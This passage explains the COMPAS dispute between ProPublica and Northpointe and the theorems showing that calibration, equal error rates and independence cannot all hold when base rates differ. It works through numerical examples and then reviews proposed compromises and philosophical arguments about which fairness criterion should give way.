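| False negative rate | Separation | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk label | Sufficiency | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest, among those with a low-risk label | Sufficiency | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica's case rested on error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be labeled higher risk. White defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black ones to be labeled low risk. The gap remained when only scores of 8 to 10 counted as risky, with a false positive rate of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants.

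In Northpointe's reply, William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan argued that a judge needs to know how often each label turns out to be wrong. The higher-risk label was wrong for 37% of the Black defendants and 41% of the White defendants who received it. They also pointed out that overall accuracy was similar for both races. ProPublica also found this in its own analysis, where COMPAS ranked the risks in pairs of defendants correctly about 62% of the time for both races.

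Each side was right about its own measure. Both sets of percentages can be true because the base rates of new arrests differed, at 51% for the Black defendants and 39% for the White defendants. The next section proves that this kind of conflict is unavoidable except in special cases.

However, Northpointe's claim fits the data less closely than ProPublica's. The 4-point gap for the higher-risk label could be chance, since the z test used earlier for selection rates gives 1.957, just below the usual cut-off of 1.96. The 6-point gap for the low-risk label gives a z of 3.7, so that label probably did not mean quite the same thing for both races. This gap runs in the opposite direction from ProPublica's complaint, because Black defendants with a low-risk label had more new arrests than White defendants with the same label. By this measure, COMPAS was, if anything, too lenient towards Black defendants.

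ProPublica also compared Black and white defendants of the same age, sex and criminal history who faced similar charges and had the same record of later arrests. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. This shows that something else in the questionnaire differed by race, but not whether it was a useful predictor of crime, a proxy for race or both.

### Problems with the data

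An error in ProPublica's table went unnoticed for three years. The court records ended in April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could be followed for two full years. ProPublica dropped the people scored after that date who had no new arrest but kept the 998 who had one. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that this error had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. Northpointe also missed it and used the same data in its reply.

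| After Barenstein's correction | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 43% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 49% |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk label | 55% | 49% |

The false positive rates are unchanged because they depend only on people without a new arrest, whom ProPublica had selected correctly, so its main finding holds. But the higher-risk label was wrong much more often than either side thought, including for about half of the White defendants who had it. The gap between the races in how often the label was wrong also grows to 6 points, which is too large to attribute to chance.

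A more basic problem is that these records use arrests as a substitute for crimes. Bao, Zhou and colleagues warn in *It's COMPASlicated* that the difference between the two varies with race, because police patrol some areas more heavily than others. Correcting for this could reverse the result on sufficiency. Suppose that 60 of the 349 White defendants in ProPublica's table with a higher-risk label and no new arrest had reoffended without being caught, and that the records of Black defendants were complete. The higher-risk label would then be right for 66% of White defendants and 63% of Black defendants. Nobody knows the number of undetected crimes, so reanalyzing these records cannot show whether the result would reverse.

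The table also fits the decision poorly. Bao and colleagues note that US courts accept few reasons for detaining someone before trial beyond preventing flight and violent crime, whereas ProPublica's main analysis counts most new arrests over two years, often long after the case has ended. Northpointe's separate score for violent crime is closer to what a court needs to know, but only 20% of the people it marked as higher risk were later arrested for a violent offence. Its false positive rate was 38% for Black defendants and 18% for White defendants. ProPublica did not analyse a third score, which covered the risk of missing a court date.

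Despite these problems, the Broward records became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) credits them with drawing attention to the subject but identifies several limits to their continued use as a general benchmark. Bao and colleagues advise researchers not to use them to demonstrate new methods. On several occasions, one member of their team had reviewed papers that treated a high-risk prediction as the result a defendant would want, simply because it was labeled "positive" in the data.

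### What happened to the tool

COMPAS remained in use after the dispute, and Northpointe changed its name to Equivant. Michigan's *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) covers using the tool in the reports that judges read before sentencing. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) describes the company's plan to replace its pretrial scale in California with one tested on Californians. The main assessment dates from 1996, and Equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes* presents a full revision called COMPAS-R Core. ProPublica's percentages describe one county's use of the tool in 2013 and 2014, so they can't show whether the newer versions have the same gaps. The formula remained a trade secret, which led to a court case that a later section covers.

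### Treating similar people alike

Independence, separation and sufficiency all compare averages, so a system can satisfy any of them and still treat particular people arbitrarily. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a different standard in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). *Individual fairness* requires a system to treat similar people similarly. If M(x) is the probability that person x gets the favourable decision, then for every pair of people x and y

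|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y),

where d(x, y) is a number that measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand. If two loan applicants are 0.02 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 2 percentage points.

This rules out most ordinary thresholds. A bank that approves everyone with a score above 0.80 lends to an applicant who scores 0.81 but not to one who scores 0.79. If d is the difference in their scores, the bank would have to raise the probability of approval gradually as scores rise, and so decide some cases partly at random.

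The greater difficulty is choosing d, the measure of how similar two people are. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who said that three past arrests told her almost nothing about a Black man, because the police there arrested Black men all the time for trivial things. Three arrests of a White man, she said, suggested serious trouble. A measure that counts arrests would treat the two men as alike, while one that tries to count crimes would not. Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure to be public and open to debate, and suggested that a regulator or civil rights organisation might supply it. Making the measure public exposes disagreement about it, but people who disagree about what makes two defendants similar will also disagree about whether the system is fair.

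### The same argument in educational testing

Psychologists had argued over similar definitions half a century earlier. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, they asked whether admissions and employment tests were unfair to Black candidates. T. Anne Cleary proposed in 1968 that a test is biased if it consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for members of one group. Her definition is close to sufficiency. At two of the three colleges Cleary studied, the test showed no such bias, and at the third it predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

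Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a college could use a test that met Cleary's standard and still admit far fewer members of a group than could do the work. He wanted the groups' selection rates to be in proportion to their rates of success. If 60% of one group and 40% of another would succeed, a college that admits 30% of the first should admit 20% of the second. Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 that everyone who would succeed should have the same chance of selection, whatever their group. This is the half of separation that concerns people with the good outcome.

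Richard Darlington had already shown in 1971 that several such definitions generally contradict one another when the groups' average results differ. In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick added that some also contradict themselves. For instance, a college can get one answer by applying Thorndike's rule to admitting applicants who would succeed and another by applying it to rejecting those who would fail. The researchers never agreed on a definition, and interest had faded by the early 1980s.

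## Why can the main fairness criteria not all be met at once?

Suppose a system predicts who will be arrested again in two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 500 people will be, a base rate of 50%. In group B, 300 will be, a base rate of 30%. The system flags some people as higher risk. In each group, it flags 70% of the people who will be arrested again, and 70% of the people it flags are later arrested.

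| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, flagged | 350 | 210 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 150 | 90 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 150 | 90 |
| No new arrest, not flagged | 350 | 610 |

In group A, the 350 correct flags must be 70% of all flags, so the system makes 500 flags, 150 of them wrong. In group B, the same calculation gives 210 correct flags and 90 wrong ones. The false positive rate is therefore 150 out of 500 in group A, or 30%, and 90 out of 700 in group B, or 12.9%. Among people with no new arrest, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged. No redesign can change these rates while the base rates and the two 70% figures stay the same.

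### The equation behind the example

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general rule. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. In a group of N people, the system makes p × (1 − FNR) × N correct flags and (1 − p) × FPR × N wrong ones. The ratio of wrong flags to correct flags must equal (1 − PPV) / PPV, so

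(1 − p) × FPR / (p × (1 − FNR)) = (1 − PPV) / PPV,

which rearranges to

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the first factor, the odds of the outcome, can differ between them. The odds are 1 in group A and 0.43 in group B, so group A's false positive rate must be 2.33 times group B's. With the COMPAS base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.6. The actual ratio was about 1.9, partly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black defendants than White defendants among those who had a new arrest.

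A designer can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up one of the other two equalities. Lowering group A's rate to 12.9% with the same PPV would mean flagging only 30% of the people in group A who will have a new arrest, instead of 70%. Raising group B's rate to 30% while still flagging 70% of the people in group B who will have a new arrest would add 120 wrong flags and lower the PPV in group B to 50%.

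Changing the cut-off doesn't resolve the conflict. Chouldechova found that COMPAS's error rates differed by race across the range of possible cut-offs, and the equation requires some difference at any cut-off where the PPVs match. This matters most when a flag leads to a harsher penalty. If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, people in group A who would not have been rearrested serve about two months longer on average than such people in group B (12 × 0.171).

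The one exception is a system with no false positives. If it flagged 70% of the people who would have a new arrest in each group and nobody else, the PPV would be 100%, the FPR zero and the FNR 30% in both groups. But PPV covers only the people who are flagged. Among those who aren't, 23% in group A would have a new arrest (150 of 650), compared with 11% in group B (90 of 790). The system would therefore fail sufficiency, which requires people with the same label, flagged or not flagged, to have the same arrest rate in both groups.

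### The proof for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the problem also applies to scores between 0 and 1, even though a score contains more information than a flag. Their proof uses calibration within groups and their weaker form of separation, which compares only average scores.

Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If 200 people in a group have a score of 0.30, their scores add up to 60, and 60 of them have the outcome. The same holds at every other score, so the group's scores add up to the number of its members who have the outcome.

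Now let m₁ be the average score of the people who have the outcome and m₀ the average score of those who don't. The group's average is a weighted mix of the two:

p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ = p, or p × (1 − m₁) = (1 − p) × m₀.

The left side of the second equation is the total amount by which the scores of people with the outcome fall short of 1, and the right side is the total amount by which everyone else's scores exceed 0. These totals are always equal when the score is calibrated.

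Separation requires m₁ and m₀ to be the same in both groups. In group A, where p is 0.5, the equation becomes 1 − m₁ = m₀. In group B, where p is 0.3, it becomes 0.3 × (1 − m₁) = 0.7 × m₀. Substituting the first equation into the second gives 0.3 × m₀ = 0.7 × m₀, so m₀ must be 0 and m₁ must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the score must predict perfectly, with exactly 1 for everyone who has the outcome and exactly 0 for everyone else.

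The same argument works for any two base rates that differ. If they are equal, the two equations are identical and the conflict disappears. A system could then satisfy all the conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, although that wouldn't help tell people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the result does not depend on the method used to produce the scores. It applies to estimates by a judge or a computer, whether or not they use group membership.

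Nobody expects exact equality in practice, so it matters what happens when the conditions nearly hold. Smola and Smola prove that for a score that is calibrated within both groups,

average distance between score and outcome ≤ largest gap in average scores / difference in base rates.

The gaps are between people in the two groups who have the same outcome. In the example, the base rates are 20 percentage points apart. If a regulator allowed gaps of up to 0.02, the average distance between score and outcome could be at most 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10. A calibrated score that gave everyone either 0.05 or 0.95 would just meet this limit, but few real systems can predict people's outcomes that accurately. If the base rates were only 2 points apart, the limit would be 1, which any score would meet.

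The base rates in all these formulas are the recorded ones, so biased records can create a conflict that accurate data would not contain.

### The other two pairs

Independence also conflicts with both of the other criteria. If each score corresponds to the same outcome rate in both groups, and both groups have the same distribution of scores, then their overall outcome rates must be equal. In the example, a calibrated score averages 0.50 in group A and 0.30 in group B, so the distributions cannot match. Even perfect prediction fails independence when the groups' outcome rates differ.

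Independence conflicts with separation because the earlier proof about features stripped of group information also applies to scores and flags.

| Pair of criteria | What can satisfy both when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency and separation | Only perfect prediction |
| Independence and separation | Only a score that carries no information about the outcome |
| Independence and sufficiency | Nothing |

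Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, adds another measure that many people would find intuitive, the number of people flagged divided by the number who have the outcome. By this measure, a system looks harsh if it flags 40% of a group in which 30% reoffend, and lenient if it flags 10% of a group in which 20% reoffend. Miconi proves that, leaving aside perfect and trivial systems, this ratio must differ between groups if the system fully satisfies either separation or sufficiency.

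But a system can satisfy parts of several criteria. In each group, the system at the start of this section flags exactly as many people as are later arrested, so it is equally harsh to both. It also has equal PPVs and equal false negative rates. The groups differ in their false positive rates and in the share of unflagged people who are later arrested. Miconi mentions this combination as one a designer might choose.

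As long as base rates differ, a critic can therefore always find a measure on which an imperfect system looks biased. Miconi warns against using this as an excuse. The theorems show that some gap must exist, but a particular gap may be much larger than necessary or have nothing to do with base rates.

### Keeping calibration and equalising one error rate

Since calibration and full separation are incompatible, a natural compromise is to keep calibration and equalise only one kind of error. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that this is sometimes possible but has a strange drawback.

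They extend the two error rates to scores. The false positive rate becomes m₀, the average score of people without the outcome, and the false negative rate becomes 1 − m₁. By the equation in the proof above, calibration ties these two together in each group:

false negative rate = (1 − p)/p × false positive rate.

On a graph of one error rate against the other, each group's calibrated scores lie on a straight line. The line runs from perfect prediction, where both error rates are zero, to the point where everyone in the group gets the group's base rate as their score. The lines of two groups with different base rates meet only at perfect prediction, which also shows why calibration and separation conflict.

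Suppose the best calibrated score available for group A has a false positive rate of 0.24, and the best one for group B has a rate of 0.15. If nobody can improve group A's score, the only way to equalise the rates is to make group B's worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by withholding information. For a randomly chosen share α of group B, the system ignores everything it knows about the person and returns the group's base rate, 0.30. This keeps the score calibrated, and the share needed is

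α = (0.24 − 0.15) / (0.30 − 0.15) = 0.60.

So 60% of group B would get a score of 0.30 whatever their record. Group B's false negative rate would rise from 0.35 to 0.56, further from group A's 0.24, and nobody in group A would benefit.

A better method could spread the loss more evenly within group B, but it could not reduce the total. Each false positive rate corresponds to a single point on group B's line, so any calibrated score that equalises the false positive rates gives group B the same error rates. Pleiss and colleagues also prove that a calibrated score can equalise a second error rate, or a second weighted combination of the two, only if it predicts perfectly.

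Sometimes a calibrated system cannot equalise even one error rate. If group A's false positive rate were 0.35, group B could not match it, because giving everyone in group B the base rate produces only 0.30. This happened with the COMPAS data, where Pleiss and colleagues could not equalise the false positive rates of Black and White defendants without giving up calibration. On census records used to predict income, they could equalise the false negative rates of men and women, but the gap in false positive rates grew. The compromise did little harm only in a dataset on heart disease, where a combined error measure that counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm was already almost equal for middle-aged adults and seniors.

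The researchers conclude that practitioners may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to try to combine them. For a case like COMPAS, they recommend collecting more or better data on the group with the higher error rate, since improving predictions for that group narrows the gap without harming anyone.

### How large the conflict is

The impossibility proofs show when the criteria conflict, but a designer also needs to know by how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact answer for scores that are calibrated overall. This means that 30% of all the people with a score of 0.30 have the outcome, although the rate may differ between groups. For such a score,

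weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × Δ.

*Miscalibration* is the gap between the groups in how often people with the same score have the outcome. *Imbalance* is the gap between the groups in the average score of people with the same outcome. The mean squared error is the average of (Y − S)², where Y is 1 for people who have the outcome and 0 for those who don't, and S is the score. Δ is group A's share of the people who have the outcome minus its share of those who don't. In the example, group A makes up 500 of the 800 people with a new arrest (0.625) and 500 of the 1,200 without one (0.417), so Δ is 0.208.

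If a score for these people has a mean squared error of 0.20, the two kinds of unfairness must add up to 0.20 × 0.208 = 0.042. A model with half the error would halve this total to 0.021. If the error stays the same, a designer can reduce one kind of unfairness only by increasing the other.

Each gap's weight is the share of the population it concerns, multiplied by g × (1 − g), where g is group A's share of those people. A gap therefore counts most when it concerns many people and both groups are well represented among them.

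The flags from the start of the section provide a check. Of the 800 flagged people, 560 have a new arrest, and so do 240 of the 1,200 people who were not flagged, so a flag is equivalent to a score of 0.70 and no flag to 0.20. The mean squared error of these scores is 0.18, and the total should be 0.18 × 0.208 = 0.0375.

| Gap between group A and group B | Size | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
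| New arrests among flagged people | 0 | 0.094 | 0 |
| New arrests among unflagged people | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.025 |
| Average score of people with a new arrest | 0 | 0.094 | 0 |
| Average score of people without one | 0.086 | 0.146 | 0.0125 |

The contributions do add up to 0.0375. Two thirds of this total comes from miscalibration among people without a flag. Someone who looked only at PPVs and false positive rates would miss that miscalibration.

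The proof uses covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let A be 1 for members of group A and 0 for everyone else, and write C for the weighted miscalibration and B for the weighted imbalance. The covariance of outcome and group splits into a part found among people with the same score, which is C, and a part that runs through the score. The covariance of score and group splits in the same way by outcome:

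cov(Y, A) = C + cov(S, A)

cov(S, A) = B + (m₁ − m₀) × var(Y) × Δ.

Here m₁ and m₀ are averages over both groups together. Since cov(Y, A) is var(Y) × Δ, the two lines combine into

B + C = var(Y) × (1 − (m₁ − m₀)) × Δ.

For a score that is calibrated overall, the product of the first two factors is the mean squared error. In the example, var(Y) is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and m₁ − m₀ is 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25, so the error is 0.24 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.18, as before. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows, because if every gap is zero, then either the error or Δ is zero, and Δ is zero only when the base rates are equal.

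A more accurate score leaves less total unfairness to distribute, so Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness go together more than people assume. But the total is a net figure. A gap that disadvantages group A cancels one of the same weighted size that disadvantages group B, so a small total can result from two large gaps. A more accurate model can also have a larger gap on the measure that a court or regulator cares about. And if the records are biased, a lower error only means that the score matches them more closely.

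### What happened when fairness tools met the identity

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on four public datasets. They compared groups by race in the COMPAS records, by sex in US census data on income, and by age in German credit applications and a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign. No model received the attribute used to define the groups.

They first trained four common types of model on more and more inputs. The models became more accurate, and the total unfairness fell almost exactly as the identity implies. This is mainly a check on the calculations, since the identity must hold for any score that is calibrated overall. The split between miscalibration and imbalance was less predictable. It shifted as they added inputs, and some gaps changed direction.

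They then applied nine methods from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, two widely used software libraries for reducing bias. This experiment is more informative because the identity does not determine how much accuracy a method loses or where it moves the unfairness. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other. They also tended to make predictions less accurate, which increased the total unfairness.

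The same thing happened when the researchers trained models with a penalty for imbalance. As they raised the penalty, imbalance fell, but miscalibration and the total grew. In another version, they penalised only the imbalance among people who had the outcome. In some datasets, this also reduced the imbalance among people without it. In the COMPAS data, it reversed that second imbalance, so that the other group was disadvantaged.

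Such methods can still be useful. An employer who mainly wants to avoid overlooking qualified women might accept worse calibration in exchange. But reporting only the metric that a method was designed to improve overstates what the method achieved.

The identity also covers only these two kinds of unfairness. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that one group can face higher error rates than another for reasons unrelated to conflicts between metrics, such as unpredictable outcomes, too few records, or a model too simple to fit that group's pattern.

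### Outcomes with more than two values

All the proofs so far that involve separation assume a yes-or-no outcome. When a system predicts a quantity, such as income or the share of a loan a borrower will repay, calibration and separation can sometimes both hold even if its predictions are imperfect.

Elzayn and Goldin construct a case that can be illustrated with loans. The share of a loan that borrowers repay is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the lender's only input is whether a borrower will repay more than half. The lender predicts a share of 0.75 for those who will and 0.25 for everyone else. Group A makes up 90% of the borrowers who repay more than half and 10% of the others, but within each of these two sets of borrowers, the share repaid is unrelated to group.

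The predictions are calibrated in both groups, because borrowers with a prediction of 0.75 repay 75% on average in either group. Separation also holds, because any two borrowers who repay the same share get the same prediction. Yet the predictions are far from perfect, and group A repays 70% on average while group B repays 30%.

This works only because the input captures the whole difference between the groups and depends on nothing but the outcome. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the conflict returns if group A's share of borrowers only rises, or only falls, as the share repaid increases, and if the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome. The loan example breaks the second condition, because the prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 as repayment passes one half. Lenders rarely have an input that sorts borrowers so cleanly, so the exception probably matters more in theory than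 in practice.

Accuracy and fairness are also less closely linked when the model predicts a quantity. The total then depends on both the size of the prediction errors and whether they are concentrated at the outcomes where one group is over-represented. A more accurate model can therefore have a larger total, which is impossible for yes-or-no outcomes.

Independence and separation can also be compatible when the outcome has more than two values. Suppose half the people in each group will have no new arrests. Most of the others will have one arrest each in group A and three each in group B. A system that flags only the people who will be arrested, and flags all of them, satisfies independence because it flags half of each group. It satisfies separation because it treats people with the same number of arrests alike. Its flags are also informative. But flagged people in group B tend to have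 more arrests than flagged people in group A, so the system fails sufficiency. Independence and sufficiency remain incompatible for any kind of outcome whose distribution differs between the groups.

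## Can the conflict be avoided, and if not, which criterion should give way?

The impossibility proofs require exact equality, apply every criterion to the same score or flag, and treat the groups' base rates as fixed. Researchers have tried dropping each of these conditions, always with some drawback. Others accept the conflict and argue about which criterion fairness requires.

### Accepting small gaps

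Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked what becomes possible if the criteria only have to hold approximately.

Suppose 50% of group A and 40% of group B will be arrested again. A system flags 70% of these people in each group, and 70% of its flags are correct in each group. Its false positive rates are then 30% for group A and 20% for group B. If each measure may differ between the groups by up to 5 percentage points, the system could instead flag 67.5% of future arrests in group A and 72.5% in group B, with 72.5% of flags correct in group A and 67.5% in group B. The false positive rates would then be 25.6% and 23.3%, which reduces that gap from 10 points to 2.3 but creates 5-point gaps in the other two measures. If only 30% of group B would be arrested again, the same adjustments would leave a gap of nearly 11 points in false positive rates.

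Bell and colleagues looked for such compromises in five real datasets, including ones on school exams in Ukraine and loans in Taiwan. They tested 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected attribute. For each, they searched for a set of people whom a system could select with nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values across groups, assuming that 30% of its selections were wrong. They found such a set for 29 of the 32 combinations. A 5-point margin was enough when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differed by up to 20.

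The search used the recorded outcomes, which no real system has when it makes a decision. It shows that a fair selection exists, but not that a model could find it from the inputs, a problem that Bell and colleagues leave open. A margin in percentage points is also easy to meet when a system selects very few people. In a dataset on diabetes, the base rates of women and men were 45 points apart, yet a solution existed for selecting 5% to 10% of patients. A system that selects 5% of them finds fewer than 6% of the people with the disease, which limits how far the rates for women and men can differ. A false positive rate of 6% is also within 5 points of a rate of 1%, although it is six times as high.

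### Calibrated scores and equal errors

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require only the score to be calibrated and only the decision based on it to have equal error rates. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might have base rates of 50% and 30%. In both groups, a system flags 70% of the people who will be arrested again and 20% of those who won't.

| | Group A | Group B |
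|---|---|---|
| New arrests among flagged people | 350 of 450 (78%) | 210 of 350 (60%) |
| New arrests among unflagged people | 150 of 550 (27%) | 90 of 650 (14%) |

If each person's score equals the percentage in their cell of the table, the scores are calibrated within both groups. A judge who detains everyone with a score above 0.50 will detain exactly the flagged people, so the error rates are equal too.

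But a flag now means a 78% risk in group A and a 60% risk in group B, so the flags fail sufficiency. The judge's cutoff must also lie between 0.27 and 0.60. A judge who used 0.65 would detain nobody in group B. Reich and Vijaykumar's full method keeps more detail in the scores, but it requires each person's group membership and changes some scores at random. It also assumes that whoever receives the scores will apply one known cutoff, which judges may not do.

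Applied to COMPAS, the method removed the racial gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. Reich and Vijaykumar also simulated a lender, using survey data on whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and bills. With the most accurate score, the lender approved 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with higher education and 66.1% of those without. With their method, it approved 72.7% of both groups, and its expected loss rose by about 3%. Leaving out sensitive data was worse for both groups and for the lender. It reduced the approval rates for creditworthy applicants to 60.3% with higher education and 51.8% without, and raised the expected loss by 14%.

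A system can also decide only some cases and pass the rest to a person. If the cases it keeps have equal base rates across groups, it can satisfy every criterion on those cases. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey by one of Kleinberg's co-authors, points out that the criteria then conflict again in the process as a whole, which includes the person's decisions.

### Changing the base rates

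The conflict would disappear if the groups' base rates were equal. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, study situations where people choose how to behave partly because of how a system will classify them. For example, taxpayers may report their income honestly to avoid an audit.

In the model, complying costs a person c, and a favourable decision is worth r, which Penn and Patty call the *stakes*. The person complies if

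r × (t − f) ≥ c,

where t is the chance of a favourable decision for someone who complies and f the chance for someone who doesn't. Suppose these chances are 70% and 20% in both groups, so complying brings an expected gain of r/2. The cost follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. With nothing at stake, half of group X complies, because those people would rather comply anyway, but only 16% of group Y does. If a favourable decision is worth 2 to members of group Y and nothing to members of group X, half of each group complies. The base rates now match, so the system can have both equal error rates and equal positive predictive values.

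The institution has moved the inequality from the decisions to their consequences. A government that fined one racial group more than another for the same offence would still be open to the charge of unfairness. Penn and Patty show that equal stakes are sometimes enough, but the result isn't always desirable. In one of their examples, the groups' compliance rates match only if the institution penalises compliance, which lowers the rates from 50% and 84% to 16%. The approach also can't help where the facts are already settled, as with a medical diagnosis or a past crime.

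### Coins and rooms

If no method satisfies every criterion, perhaps fairness does not require them all. Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that at most one of the usual criteria is necessary for fairness.

Each person in Hedden's example gets a weighted coin at random, labeled with its true probability of landing heads, and then goes to one of two rooms at random. An algorithm uses the probability on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

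| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

Hedden concludes that the algorithm is perfectly fair, because it ignores the rooms and nobody could predict the tosses better. But it fails independence and separation, and its predictions of heads are right more often in room A, even though the base rates are equal. The errors differ because most coins in room A clearly favour one side, while the coins in room B are all close to even. A perfectly fair algorithm meets every requirement of fairness, so none of the criteria it fails can be a requirement. Only calibration within groups could still be one, because a coin labelled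 0.75 has the same chance of landing heads in either room.

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply to Hedden written with Eleonora Viganò and others. They argue that the label on a coin describes only that coin, whereas a machine-learning model judges an applicant from data about other people. Hertweck accepts Hedden's logic but thinks it leaves open what fairness requires of such models. Hedden's paper partly answers this. If borrowers are randomly assigned to two rooms, any well-calibrated predictor of loan default may have different error rates in each room without treating anyone unfairly because of their room. Unlike a randomly assigned room, race influences both what happens to people and what the records contain. Hedden acknowledges this, and allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness. The example shows that unequal error rates don't prove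 a system unfair, but it doesn't establish whether the gap in COMPAS resulted from unfairness.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticizes calibration, the criterion that Hedden keeps. Hu argues that because everyone belongs to many groups, a calibrated score can mean different things for different people, contrary to the usual defense of calibration. Hu imagines a score of 8 that goes with an 80% risk among both Black and White people, and among both 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds. Emily, a 20-year-old White woman, has that score. Among people with an 8, the risk is 80% for White people, 67.5% for women and 70% for 20-year-old White women. Calibration by race doesn't determine which figure applies to her. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every possible group.

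Calibrating a score for more groups, including combinations of race, sex and age, makes it more informative, though Hu denies that this solves the problem. The objection also applies to other criteria that compare group averages, so it is not a reason to prefer equal error rates.

Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and all coins in room B 30% of the time. The only calibrated score depends on the room. Hedden would rather use group membership than give up calibration. Many people would find that hard to accept if the groups were races instead of rooms. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, adds that in ordinary hiring we don't assume a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias.

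### What error rates can reveal

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that calibration is about what to believe, while fairness is about how to act. A judge may know exactly how risky each defendant is and still be more willing to lock up innocent members of one race. Hellman therefore looks at the ratio between the two error rates, because it suggests how a decision-maker weighs one kind of mistake against the other. In ProPublica's original figures, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants, but about half the false negative rate for White defendants. On its face, the system gave much less weight to mistakes that harmed the defendant when the defendant was Black.

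But the ratio can differ even when the decision-maker treats everyone alike. In Hedden's example it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the algorithm uses the same cutoff in both. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a sign of possible unfairness, not proof of it, so the example limits this view but does not refute it.

There is also a practical argument for equal error rates. When an institution knows little about a group, that group's members bear the consequences of its mistakes. Having to equalise error rates gives the institution a reason to collect better data about them.

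### One threshold for everyone

Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues defend the opposite approach in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018, expanded in 2023). They would estimate each person's risk as well as possible, weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting to set a risk threshold, and apply that threshold to everyone. They think error rates mostly reflect how risk is distributed within each group, including among people far from the threshold, a problem known as *infra-marginality*.

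Suppose everyone has either a 20% or a 60% risk of reoffending, and a court detains people whose risk is above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 20% risk | 500 | 800 |
| People with a 60% risk | 500 | 200 |
| Detained people who would not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| All people who would not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

Two people with the same risk always get the same decision, but the false positive rate is three times as high in group A as in group B. To bring it down to 11% without changing anything for group B, the court would have to release 333 of the 500 higher-risk people in group A, and 200 of those released would reoffend. If their victims were mostly neighbours who also belonged to group A, the policy would hurt the group it was supposed to help. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023), which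 Goel co-wrote, argues more generally that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off.

But a single threshold is only as fair as the estimates behind it. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. It has detailed records on one group, but knows only that 70% of a second group repay. It gives everyone in the second group a score of 0.70, which is calibrated, and lends to none of them. The bank has followed its rule, yet it has turned away every reliable borrower in that group because it couldn't identify them. The gap in error rates between the groups would reveal this. The next section discusses a further problem, caused by faults in the recorded outcomes.

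Calibration is also a weak safeguard because developers often get it without trying. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that in many settings, ordinary training with no fairness constraint produces scores that are roughly calibrated within groups. They also prove that the closer such a score comes to the best possible accuracy, the more it violates separation and independence.

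Equal error rates should therefore usually give way if the records are sound and the institution knows roughly the same amount about each group. If it knows much less about one group, better data would be more useful than either criterion. An unexplained gap in error rates is still a good reason to investigate which of these situations applies.

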